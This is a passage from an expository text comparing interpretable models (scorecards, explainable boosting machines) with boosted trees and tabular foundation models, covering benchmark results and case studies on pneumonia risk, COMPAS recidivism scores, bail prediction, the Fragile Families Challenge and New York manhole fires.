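The risk is 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points)). Suppose a woman has had a seizure before (1 point), and her recording contains epileptiform discharges (1 point) and brief rhythmic discharges (2 points). Her total is 4, so her risk is 73 per cent. If a second neurologist sees no brief rhythmic discharges in the recording, her total falls to 2 and her risk to 27 per cent. Both doctors can see from the card how much their disagreement changes her risk, though they still have to resolve it themselves.

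### Additive models, round by round

Scorecards and rule lists divide a variable such as age into a few bands, but an additive model can fit a whole curve to it. The best-known current version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how the EBM builds these curves in many small rounds.

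Suppose 11 per cent of a hospital's pneumonia patients die. The program starts by giving every patient a risk of 11 per cent. It then fits a very small decision tree to the errors, using only age. If 20 per cent of patients over 70 die and 5 per cent of the others do, the first guess was on average 9 points too low for the older group and 6 points too high for the younger one. The program corrects only a small part of these errors, perhaps a tenth, by slightly raising the age curve for patients over 70 and slightly lowering it for the rest. It then recalculates the errors and repeats the step with blood pressure, then with every other predictor, before returning to age for another round.

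After thousands of these steps, the program adds up all the small trees for age to get a single staircase-shaped curve. Because it takes turns between variables, it doesn't credit age with all of an effect that age shares with blood pressure. The program also repeats the process on different subsets of the patients and averages the curves, which smooths out chance variation in the sample.

The program can then add charts for pairs of predictors. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) explains that the program ranks pairs by how much they reduce the errors left by the single curves, and warns that this can miss pairs in which neither predictor matters alone, like the infection and the drug.

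Training an EBM is quick, though slower than fitting a plain regression. With default settings, Liyanage and Thayasivam's models took 22 seconds on a small heart disease data set, four minutes on census data about income, and nearly eight minutes on a large set of credit card transactions. After tuning, the census model took 26 seconds and was just as accurate.

To use the finished model, a doctor looks up each of the patient's values on the matching curve and adds the results to a constant. Suppose the constant is −2.5, the age curve is 0.9 at age 82, and the other curves together add 0.6. The total is −1, which corresponds to a 27 per cent risk of death. If the age curve is 0.3 at age 70, an 82-year-old's odds of death are 1.8 times those of an otherwise identical 70-year-old.

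### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, American researchers compared several models for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and that the hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them.

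The rule therefore described the records correctly but was dangerous as a guide to admissions. Suppose 15 per cent of asthma patients would die with ordinary care but only 8 per cent die with intensive care, and 11 per cent of other patients die. A model trained on records in which the asthma patients received intensive care would give them a lower risk than the others. A hospital that sent them home because of that prediction would take away the treatment that had kept their death rate low. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

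In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients. The asthma effect appeared again, this time in its own chart. If the 82-year-old in the example above also has asthma, and the chart gives asthma −0.3, her total falls to −1.3 and her risk falls from 27 to 21 per cent. A doctor who knows the reason for the effect can set the asthma value to zero, which returns her risk to 27 per cent. If asthma should raise her risk, the doctor can make the value positive instead.

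Editing the chart is safer than deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model. Without an asthma column, part of the same effect could show up under wheezing or inhaler prescriptions, where it would be harder to spot. If the column stays in during training, most of the effect appears in the asthma chart, where the doctor can correct it.

An edit like this usually makes the model look less accurate, because the old records still show asthma patients surviving. Few asthma patients received ordinary care, so doctors can't tell from those records how high the asthma value should be and have to set it from other evidence. They can also correct only the charts that strike them as odd, so a misleading curve that looks plausible will stay in the model.

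### When there are too many curves

This kind of checking gets harder as the model grows. An EBM with 100 predictors has 100 curves and may also have charts for some of the 4,950 possible pairs. A doctor could study every chart in an afternoon, but working out one patient's risk by hand would mean looking up at least 100 values. A pattern like the asthma effect might also be spread over five related curves, each tilted too slightly to notice.

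Krishnamoorthy notes that EBMs have no built-in limit on size, whereas his method sets a maximum number of parts in advance. On 40 data sets, 16 of them artificial and designed to contain interactions, the EBM ranked cases slightly better but needed much larger tables of values. A hospital that wants a model its doctors can check may prefer the smaller model despite its slightly worse ranking, or may start with an EBM and keep only the curves that matter most.

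### Foundation models with simple outputs

Tabular foundation models normally produce only a prediction. Some recent ones produce a simple model, or make the last step of the prediction simple. How much an outsider can inspect depends on what the network still computes for each new case.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes GAMformer as a foundation model that reads a table of past cases and produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. Nobody can follow how the network arrived at the curves, but few people could follow RiskSLIM's search either. Once the curves are produced, anyone can use them, test them on new cases or correct the value for asthma without running the network again.

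Miftachov and colleagues propose KernelICL, which predicts with a weighted average of past outcomes. In one version, a neural network picks the 20 past cases most similar to the new one. If the cases are loans and 14 of them were repaid, the predicted chance of repayment is 70 per cent. A loan officer can look at the 20 files and judge whether they resemble the applicant's, but the network's measure of similarity has no simple description. The applicant can check even less, since a bank is unlikely to show her other customers' files.

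*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents TICL³, a program that gives each case its own linear formula. It first fits one shared formula to the foundation model's predictions for all the past cases. For each new case, the network selects up to 400 similar past cases, and the program fits a correction to the shared formula's errors on them. Suppose the shared formula gives each missed payment a weight of 0.05 and the correction adds 0.02. For an applicant with three missed payments, two more than the average of one, missed payments contribute 2 × 0.07 = 0.14 to the score. The contributions add up exactly to the score, which the program converts into a probability.

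Exact sums like these still leave a lot unexplained. Another applicant with three missed payments may get a different weight for them, because the network compares her with different people. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor with a weight of zero can still affect the result by changing which past cases the network uses, and that a small change in someone's record can alter the explanation considerably. In a faster version of the method, all the weights were zero for 44 per cent of the real cases they examined, so those explanations contained no reasons.

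TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model it relies on, in tests that used at most 1,600 past cases per data set. The shared formula is the only part that an outsider could print once and apply to everyone. Eisenberg and colleagues tested the formula alone on ten data sets, and it was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent when the network also chose similar cases for a correction.

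## Benchmarks on tabular data

A bank that can fit a good scorecard or additive model still needs to know how much accuracy it would lose by using one. Researchers try to measure this with benchmarks, in which they fit many models to the same datasets and compare their predictions on cases that weren't used to fit any of them.

### Early contests

*Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) tested rules that use a single predictor. On most of the 16 datasets, the best such rule was only a few percentage points less accurate than a full decision tree. This may reflect the datasets as much as the rules, since a dataset where one predictor nearly determines the outcome is a poor test of more complicated models.

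David Hand's *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) compared simple models with the best known ones by how much each reduced the error from always predicting the most common outcome. If that baseline is wrong for 35 per cent of people, a linear formula for 22 per cent and the best known model for 20 per cent, the linear formula achieves 13 of the possible 15 points, or 87 per cent. On Hand's ten datasets, a linear method achieved about 85 per cent or more of the possible improvement. He argued that the remainder was often too small to rely on, because it could vanish when the mix of applicants changed or a bank defined "default" differently.

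In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for predicting patients' diagnoses or outcomes. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the other 137, which were at higher risk of bias, machine learning did better by about the equivalent of an increase in AUC from 0.75 to 0.81.

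The review's estimate of zero average difference between machine learning and logistic regression is imprecise. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, the average for machine learning could be anywhere from about 0.72 to 0.78 within the margin of error. Half of the studies also had no more than about 1,250 patients, and small samples favour models with few parameters.

### Simple models against each other

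Billa and colleagues compared simple and partly readable methods with each other. They ran nine methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, such as prices, and seven on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes.

The ranking was stable for numerical outcomes. The EBM, the additive model built in many small rounds, came first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation that fits the data, was in the next group. Plain linear formulas and decision trees were in the bottom group.

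For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM performed slightly better than the other methods, and naive Bayes, which treats predictors as unrelated within each outcome group, performed clearly worse. The rest had no consistent ranking. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which method would win from features of the dataset, such as its size and how much the two outcomes overlapped, and mostly failed. Trees from GOSDT, which searches for the best small tree, were about as accurate as greedily grown trees and had far fewer questions.

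An analyst predicting a yes-or-no outcome has good reason to try a small tree before a larger additive model, since the tree may do just as well. But Billa and colleagues did not test boosted trees or large neural networks, so their results can't show what a bank loses by avoiding opaque models.

### Foundation models take the lead

Two larger benchmarks do include opaque models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard that covers 51 datasets and accepts models from anyone. *Beyond IID* (2026) added BeyondArena, which has 142 datasets and includes harder tests, such as predicting for later years or new hospitals.

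Both leaderboards rank models by Elo, a rating system from chess. On each dataset, the model with the smaller error beats the other, however small the difference. If one model is rated d points above another, it should win this share of their contests:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points thus means about ten wins for every loss. The win rate is simpler, and is the share of all its match-ups that a model actually wins. Neither figure depends on how large the wins are, so the organisers also report improvability:

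improvability = (model's error − best model's error) / model's error

For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If a model's AUC is 0.75 and the best model's is 0.80, their errors are 0.25 and 0.20, and the first model's improvability is 20 per cent.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both leaderboards as they stood in October 2026. These are the BeyondArena results for the best foundation model, the best boosted trees and the best linear formula.

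| Model | Elo | Win rate | Average improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,429 | 83% | 7.8% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees, tuned) | 1,172 | 56% | 17.0% |
| Linear formula (tuned) | 908 | 25% | 29.0% |

According to the Elo formula, the linear formula should lose to Kumo-Tabular on 95 per cent of datasets and to CatBoost on 82 per cent. The top 11 of the 41 entries are foundation models, with Prior Labs' TabPFN-3.5 in third place.

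The linear formula's average covers a wide range of results, from poor on many datasets to near the top on a few. On two small TabArena datasets, one about blood donors and one about members of a fitness club, logistic regression had a higher AUC than any of the boosted trees.

A plain linear formula is also a weak test of simple models, and the EBM is a fairer one. The EBM has no entry on BeyondArena, but its best version ranks 58th of 99 on TabArena, with an Elo rating of 1,254. Kumo-Tabular ranks first with 1,957, LightGBM (another program for boosted trees) 25th with 1,411, and the best linear formula 94th with 988. Elo ratings from the two leaderboards aren't comparable, because each sets a different model at 1,000 points.

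The EBM's rank looks worse than it is because many models are entered three times, once with default settings, once with tuned settings and once with several tuned versions combined. Still, the EBM's rating implies that Kumo-Tabular would beat it on about 98 per cent of datasets.

### From ranks to accuracy

Winning on 98 per cent of datasets would matter little if the typical win were tiny. Erickson and colleagues published the AUC of every model in their first round, in 2025, so the size of the wins can be checked. The table gives the highest AUC that any version of each kind of model reached on eight of their datasets about people.

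| What the models predict | Linear formula | EBM | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad credit risks in Germany | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.796 |
| Repayment of home-equity credit (FICO) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Serious late payment by borrowers | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Default by credit-card clients | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Return to hospital of diabetic patients | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
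| Customers leaving a phone company | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.932 |
| Drivers accepting a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

In the first seven rows, the EBM is within 0.01 of the best opaque model. On the FICO data, the gap of 0.002 means that out of 1,000 pairs of borrowers, each with one who repaid and one who didn't, the opaque model ranks two more pairs correctly. The last column also has a small advantage because it shows the best of about a dozen models, selected after the results were known.

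The linear formula is further behind, by 0.012 to 0.043 in the first six rows and by more than 0.11 in the last two. Among phone customers, most of its shortfall must come from leaving out curves or pairs of predictors, because the EBM adds only those and recovers nearly all of the difference. A scorecard with well-chosen bands could also recover some of it. TabArena tests the linear formula without such bands, and Erickson and colleagues note that reworking the predictors could change the ranking.

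The coupon data are an exception, which is awkward for defenders of simple models because the data come from a paper on readable rules that Rudin co-wrote. Whether a driver wants a coupon probably depends on how the time, destination, passengers and type of shop combine. An EBM can include only some of the interactions between pairs of these factors, and none among three or more.

#### Why average improvability looks so large

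Gaps this small seem inconsistent with the EBM's average improvability of 20.6 per cent on TabArena, but on the FICO data its improvability against the models of 2025 is only 1 per cent.

The same gap in AUC gives a higher improvability when the error is already close to zero. Raising the AUC from 0.79 to 0.80 cuts the error from 0.21 to 0.20, an improvability of 5 per cent. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the error, an improvability of 50 per cent. TabArena has several datasets with errors this low. In one, where the task is to predict whether airline passengers were satisfied, the EBM has an AUC of 0.986 and the best single models have 0.995, so the EBM's improvability is 64 per cent even though the gap is only 0.009. Noisy outcomes such as loan default can't produce improvabilities that high, so they have little influence on the average.

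#### What the newest models may have added

The AUCs in the table are from 2025, and foundation models have improved a lot since then. LightGBM's average improvability on TabArena rose from 8.3 per cent in 2025 to 17.1 per cent in October 2026. Since LightGBM itself hardly changed, the best error on a typical dataset must have fallen by roughly a tenth.

If that tenth applied to the FICO data, the best AUC would rise from 0.801 to about 0.82, and the EBM would be 0.02 behind instead of 0.002, a gap that would matter to a large lender. The real gain on such data is probably smaller, because noisy outcomes leave less room for improvement. Part of the fall is also luck, since the best of 99 entries will look better than the best of 40 even if no model has improved. Still, it isn't safe to assume that the gaps of 2025 hold without testing a current foundation model.

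### Which datasets get in

A benchmark's average result depends on which datasets its organisers choose. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They removed duplicates, tables made from images, data generated by a formula, and tasks no one would face in practice. Only 13 of the 196 datasets in an earlier benchmark by McElfresh and colleagues passed. Erickson and colleagues also found that benchmarks often used different versions of a dataset under the same name, sometimes with a different outcome to predict. *Beyond IID* describes a similar selection that reduced 1,128 datasets to 142.

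This care makes the new benchmarks more trustworthy than most of the old ones, but they still don't represent high-stakes decisions. TabArena's datasets include the noise of aircraft wings, the temperatures at which materials become superconducting and the contamination of hazelnut spread. In problems like these, the measurements largely determine the outcome, so a flexible model has a lot of structure to learn. In predicting wing noise, the typical error is 4.7 decibels for the linear formula, 1.9 for the EBM and 1.1 for the best foundation model. That result is irrelevant to parole decisions, but it counts as much towards the Elo ratings as a result on loan default.

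Both contests also exclude tasks that raise obvious ethical concerns. The rule is sensible for a public leaderboard, but it tends to keep out the decisions people argue about most. None of TabArena's 51 datasets is about arrests, bail or sentencing.

### How much tuning each side gets

Researchers who compare a new model with an old one often spend more effort on the new one. TabArena's organisers tried to prevent this by consulting many of the models' developers about suitable settings. For each model that could be tuned, they tested the default and 200 random combinations of settings. The first round took about 15 years of computing time.

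Tuning helps some models more than others. On the FICO data, the EBM had an AUC of 0.799 with default settings and gained nothing from tuning, while LightGBM started at 0.794 and needed tuning to reach 0.799. A small hospital with no specialist to tune its models might therefore get better results from an EBM than from boosted trees. A foundation model would do better still and usually needs no tuning, though it may need an expensive graphics processor.

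The tuned scores may overstate the accuracy a hospital would get from an EBM it could audit. TabArena fits most models eight times on overlapping parts of the data and averages the predictions, and its strongest entries also combine several tuned versions. An average of many EBMs' risk estimates no longer corresponds exactly to one set of curves that a doctor could print and check. To get such curves, a hospital would have to fit a single EBM, which might be slightly less accurate.

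Neither benchmark includes a short scorecard, a rule list or an optimised small tree, so we can't infer from an EBM's score how well a five-line scorecard would do on the same data.

Some of TabArena's organisers helped build TabPFN and other models in the benchmark, and they disclose this. The organisers publish their code and results, so rivals can check the scores.

### Calibration

TabArena's ratings for yes-or-no outcomes are based on AUC, which doesn't measure calibration. Most of the older medical research didn't examine calibration either, including 56 of the 71 studies that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed.

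For outcomes with three or more categories, TabArena uses a version of the logistic loss that RiskSLIM minimises, so calibration affects the score. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives a typical probability that the model assigned to the outcome that occurred. In predictions of whether students will drop out, stay enrolled or graduate, that probability is 56 per cent for the linear formula, 57 per cent for the EBM and 59 per cent for the best foundation model of 2025.

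The differences are much larger in the data that sorts pregnant women into low, medium and high health risk, where the three models' figures are 46, 57 and 67 per cent. One possible reason is that the file contains many nearly identical records. Copying the outcomes of the most similar past patients gave 61 per cent, which also beats the EBM. If the near-duplicates are the reason, the foundation model's lead might shrink in a clinic whose new patients resemble past ones less closely.

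### New years and new places

Most benchmarks split each dataset at random, so the test cases come from the same years and places as the cases used for fitting. *Beyond IID* uses fraud to explain when this is fair. An investigator looking for fraud among last year's transactions can test a model on a random sample of them. A bank that wants to stop fraud as it happens has to test the model on transactions later than any used for fitting, because a random split would let the model learn from transactions made after the ones it is tested on.

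BeyondArena therefore includes two other kinds of test. In some datasets, all the test cases are from a later period than the training cases. In others, whole groups are held out, such as every patient from one hospital, to simulate using a model somewhere new. In June 2026, the three foundation models tested did well on datasets of up to 100,000 rows and were competitive on later years. They lost to boosted trees and ordinary neural networks on new groups and on very large datasets. Newer foundation models now lead the overall ranking, but a model can rank high overall and still be weak on new groups.

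Billa and colleagues instead tested the methods after changing the share of people with the outcome by up to a factor of two, or holding out a whole range of a numerical outcome. The EBM and symbolic regression stayed near the top for numerical outcomes, while decision trees fell behind. The methods' performance on yes-or-no outcomes remained hard to tell apart.

Hand's warning applies when, for example, a bank starts lending in another region. If a model's AUC falls by 0.03 there, its 0.002 advantage over an EBM on the old data was a poor reason to choose it. The opaque model may still be better in the new region, but only a test there can show that. A simple model isn't automatically safer, since one that learned the asthma pattern among pneumonia patients would mislead any hospital that treats those with asthma differently.

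### Where near equality survives

Plain logistic regression no longer generally matches the best models on tabular data. It still does on some small datasets and where the effects are close to linear. On larger datasets about borrowers and customers, its AUC is now a few hundredths lower, and sometimes a tenth lower.

The claim holds up much better for additive models. An EBM came within 0.01 of the best opaque models of 2025 on loan default, diabetes and hospital readmission, and had the smallest error of any single model on medical insurance expenses. But it was 0.013 behind on a telephone company's marketing data with more than 200 predictors, and much further behind on the coupon and pregnancy data. An EBM is therefore not guaranteed to come close just because the data are about people. It is most likely to do so when the outcome is noisy, there are at most a few dozen predictors, and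 each affects the outcome mostly on its own.

A bank can't reliably tell in advance whether its records meet these conditions, since Billa and colleagues couldn't predict even which simple method would perform best. It can find out within days by fitting a scorecard, an EBM, boosted trees and a current foundation model to its older loans and comparing them on its newest ones. The foundation model is useful even if the bank never intends to use it for decisions, because it helps the bank estimate how much accuracy it would lose by using the scorecard.

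## Tests on court, infrastructure and life-outcome records

TabArena has no data on arrests, bail or sentencing, so evidence on these has to come from studies of court records. Researchers have most often used records from Broward County, Florida, where courts scored defendants with COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores under Florida's open-records laws and matched them to later arrests. Outsiders could then compare COMPAS, whose formula is secret, with public formulas on the same people.

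### Rearrest in Broward County

COMPAS starts from 137 questions. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives examples, such as whether the defendant's parents have ever been to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. It produces a score from 1 to 10, where 5 to 7 counts as medium risk and 8 or more as high. Researchers usually treat a medium or high score as a prediction that the police will arrest the defendant again within two years.

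Angelino and colleagues compared these predictions with three-rule lists from CORELS, which use only age, sex and prior offences. On held-out cases, the lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 per cent. Both figures varied by about two points between test groups, so the difference is not meaningful. Eight other methods, including random forests (averages of many decision trees), did no better. Without sex as an input, CORELS found the same two rules in all ten rounds of testing. These rules predict an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three, and they were about as accurate as COMPAS.

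*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reports a similar result from a logistic regression on age and number of previous convictions.

| Broward County | COMPAS | Two-predictor formula |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 65.4% | 66.8% |
| Black defendants not rearrested, but predicted to be | 44.8% | 45.6% |
| White defendants not rearrested, but predicted to be | 23.5% | 25.3% |
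| Black defendants rearrested, but not predicted to be | 28.0% | 21.6% |
| White defendants rearrested, but not predicted to be | 47.7% | 46.1% |

A more flexible model that used seven facts about each defendant was right 65.2 per cent of the time. In Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), Farid calls the formula "kind of obvious", since young people with many convictions are high-risk.

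The formula and the CORELS lists both reproduce the racial gap that ProPublica had criticised in COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because Black defendants in the Broward records tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants, so a formula that counts youth and past crimes gives them higher scores on average. Publishing the formula shows people which lines produce the gap, but doesn't close it.

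The comparison favors the simple models because the researchers fitted them to Broward records. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that COMPAS seems to have been developed for people on parole. Broward used it before trial, and a version refitted to Broward might have done better. Outsiders can't check this because the answers to COMPAS's questions about jobs and drugs aren't public. But a county choosing between the two tools has to compare the COMPAS it can buy with a list it can fit to its own records for almost nothing.

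### Whether COMPAS is complicated or only secret

Dressel and Farid contrast two predictors with 137, which exaggerates the difference. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, object that COMPAS collects many facts about a person's changing circumstances but uses relatively few of them in its risk score. The documentation, as summarised by Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, supports this objection. The general score uses 28 inputs, which are the person's current age, their age at first arrest, and 26 questions that are combined into three sub-scores.

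According to the same documentation, the score is a weighted sum in which each extra year of age lowers the risk by a fixed amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this without seeing the formula. At any given age, the lowest score should belong to someone with no record before the current arrest. If each year of age has the same effect, these lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age, but in the Broward data they form a curve. Rudin and colleagues estimate that ageing from 20 to 30 lowers the raw score by 0.56, while ageing from 55 to 65 lowers it by only 0.21. The estimate depends on assumptions about the rest of the formula that only its owner could confirm.

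The bend in the age effect matters because ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect when it fitted its own formula to the COMPAS scores. It concluded that race affected the scores after allowing for age and criminal record. If the true effect is curved and one group is younger, a straight line leaves part of the age effect unexplained, and race can appear to account for it. After subtracting a curved age effect, Rudin and colleagues found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race. Nobody outside the company can settle the question, but researchers could do so quickly if the formula were published.

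The 2018 paper calls COMPAS complicated because it needs so many inputs, whereas *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* treats it as opaque only because it is secret. Publishing the formula would make the calculation easy to follow but not make the questionnaire easier to fill in correctly. Rudin and colleagues found many people with long criminal histories and low scores. Typing errors could explain these scores, or COMPAS may give past crimes less weight than people expect. With the two-rule list, a clerk could tell which by checking the file.

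### Larger records and other places

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,954 people from Broward and about 250,000 records from Kentucky. They fitted models to predict six kinds of new charge, such as violent or drug charges, within six months and within two years. The table gives AUCs for charges of any kind.

| Records and period | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
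| Broward, two years | 0.670 | 0.655 |
| Kentucky, two years | 0.745 | 0.759 |
| Kentucky, six months | 0.761 | 0.785 |

In the Broward data, no method was consistently best. In the Kentucky data, which had over 100 times as many records, boosted trees scored highest on all 12 tasks. The best readable models, usually additive ones, scored 0.004 to 0.015 lower. A three-line card from RiskSLIM, which gives one point for at least two past arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five, did worse than the other readable models. It was also slightly less accurate than the Public Safety Assessment, a public scorecard that Kentucky already used.

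Boosted trees have a small but consistent advantage in Kentucky, which suggests that the ties in Broward are partly due to the small number of records there. None of these studies tested a tabular foundation model. Such a model could probably gain more in Kentucky, where there are enough records to reveal weak patterns.

Moving a model between places reduced accuracy far more than choosing a readable one. In predicting any new charge within two years, standard methods trained in Kentucky had AUCs 0.035 to 0.060 lower in Broward than the same methods trained in Broward. Readable models trained in Broward lost 0.046 to 0.120 in Kentucky. The risk of a new charge peaks between ages 18 and 29 in Broward but in the early to mid-thirties in Kentucky. Wang and colleagues also counted any new charge in Broward but only charges that led to conviction in Kentucky, so some of the loss may come from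 the different definitions rather than from the move.

#### What yes-or-no accuracy hides

Dressel and Farid also asked people recruited online to predict rearrest from short descriptions, and the participants were right 62 per cent of the time on average. Holsinger and colleagues objected that the task was easy because participants saw only relevant facts and were told after every answer whether they had been right, feedback judges rarely get.

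*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with 645 people. Under similar conditions, participants were right 64 per cent of the time, COMPAS 65 per cent and a logistic regression 68 per cent. For violent rearrest, participants without feedback were right 60 per cent of the time, while COMPAS and the regression were both right 89 per cent of the time. But only 11 per cent of these defendants were rearrested for violence, so always predicting no violent rearrest would also have been right 89 per cent of the time.

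Very different models can therefore have similar accuracy on yes-or-no predictions. Lin and colleagues saw this again in records from two other states, where they could add ten facts about matters such as work and drinking. The extra facts hardly changed the regression's accuracy, because few people had a predicted risk above 50 per cent with or without them, but they did improve its ranking of people by risk. A court that wants to offer supervision to the riskiest tenth needs a good ranking, so two predictors may not be enough, even if they are as accurate as 137 on yes-or-no predictions.

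### Bail and the people nobody observed

Judges who set bail in New York are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will come back to court. In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used boosted trees to predict this for people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They estimated that by detaining the people the model ranked riskiest, instead of those the judges chose, courts could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number in jail, or detain up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more missed dates. The judges had released almost half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released from this group failed to appear.

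Nobody knows whether the detained defendants would have returned to court if released. Suppose two 20-year-old men have identical files. A judge releases the one whose mother has come to court and detains the other, who has told his lawyer he is leaving the state. The model uses only the files, so it predicts that the detained man would have behaved like the released one. If judges often act on such facts, and are right to, detained defendants are riskier than released defendants with the same files, and the model's advantage is overstated.

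Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The model chooses ten of the lenient judges' 90 to detain. Because all 90 were released, their behaviour is on record, and the researchers can compare missed court dates among the remaining 80 with those among the strict judges' 80 without guessing what any detained person would have done. The model chose better than the strict judges. But this test covers only decisions to detain more people. It can't show what would happen if a court released people whom even lenient judges detain, and the estimate of 41.9 per cent fewer detentions depends on such releases.

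The study compared the trees with judges, but an opaque model can beat judges without being better than a simple one. The study also compared the trees with a logistic regression. Among the 1 per cent of defendants each model rated riskiest, about 56 per cent of those picked by the trees missed court, compared with about 46 per cent of those picked by the regression. Among the riskiest quarter, the figures were about 30 and 28 per cent. The trees would therefore offer little gain to a court that detains a quarter of defendants, but much more to one that wants to identify the few most likely to abscond.

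Jongbin Jung and colleagues looked for a rule that a judge could apply without a computer. *Psychological AI* describes their method as select, regress and round. The analyst picks a few useful facts, fits a weight to each, then rescales the weights so that the largest becomes a chosen whole number and rounds the rest. As in FasterRisk, rescaling before rounding helps keep small weights from becoming zero.

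For bail, the rule used only the defendant's age and number of previously missed court dates. Jung and colleagues found that it performed nearly as well as complex models that used many more facts. They estimated that judges who followed it could demand bail from fewer people without an increase in missed dates, and reported similar results across 22 kinds of decision. Like the New York estimate, their bail estimate depends on what detained people would have done if released, which the records can't show. This matters less when comparing the rule with the complex models, because both can be tested on the people whom judges released, although similar performance on that group doesn't guarantee similar performance on detained people.

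### The Fragile Families Challenge

A study of American children born around 2000 provided the hardest test of whether more data and more sophisticated models improve predictions. Researchers had interviewed 4,242 families repeatedly and collected nearly 13,000 variables on them by the time the children were nine. In 2017 Matthew Salganik and colleagues invited other researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether the family struggled to pay for food or rent. The organizers released the outcomes for half the families and kept the rest for testing. 160 teams submitted predictions.

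The organisers compared them with a regression that used four predictors. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her education, marital status, and race or ethnicity), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. They scored every model by

R² = 1 − (model's squared errors / squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, only slightly better than the four-variable benchmark.

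A school would learn very little about any one child from a model with an R² of 0.2. If predicting the average grade for everyone gives a typical error of 0.7 grade points, the model reduces that error to 0.7 × √0.8, or about 0.63.

The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. Some children's outcomes were hard for every team to predict, and the choice of method made little difference.

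In a 2024 paper, Ian Lundberg and colleagues tried to explain why. They interviewed 40 of the families and divided prediction error into two parts. Learning error comes from failing to make the best possible use of the recorded facts. Irreducible error would remain even with the best use of them, because children with identical records at age nine can still turn out differently. The interviews revealed events between ages nine and 15, and circumstances the surveys had never asked about, that could lead such children to different outcomes.

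The Challenge supports using a short formula for these families, but it can't show how much of the prediction error was irreducible. Teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, so learning error was probably large too. Tabular foundation models, which arrived after the contest and often do well on small tables, might reduce the learning error, but not the error caused by events after the last interview, such as a divorce or the arrival of a good teacher.

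### Manholes in New York

If every model makes much the same mistakes, an analyst may gain more from improving the data than from changing the model. Rudin learned this from a project, begun in 2007, to predict which of New York City's manholes would catch fire or explode. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground equipment going back to the 1880s. More complex methods, including boosting, did no better than logistic regression. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* reports that the algorithms' performance on any fixed version of the data differed by at most 1 per cent.

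But power engineers could read the regression's weights and say which ones made no sense. Suppose the formula gives manholes with more cables a lower risk. An engineer who expects the opposite might check the records and find many cables listed under the wrong manhole. The team can then correct the records, refit the formula and show the engineers the new weights. In the real project, such comments exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about how the company had produced the data. Correcting these problems improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models the team found were small ones built this way.

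Rudin doesn't report how much each correction contributed to the improvement, and no second team worked with an opaque model for comparison. Boosted trees could also have used the corrected records. The project is therefore better evidence for using a readable model to find mistakes than for using one to make the final predictions. An organisation could find mistakes with a readable model and still choose boosted trees for the predictions, though in this case it would have had no reason to.

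### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Engineers can usually tell whether a manhole has exploded, but courts that want to know about crime have records of arrests instead. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) argues that a model can get better at predicting arrests while getting worse at predicting crimes.

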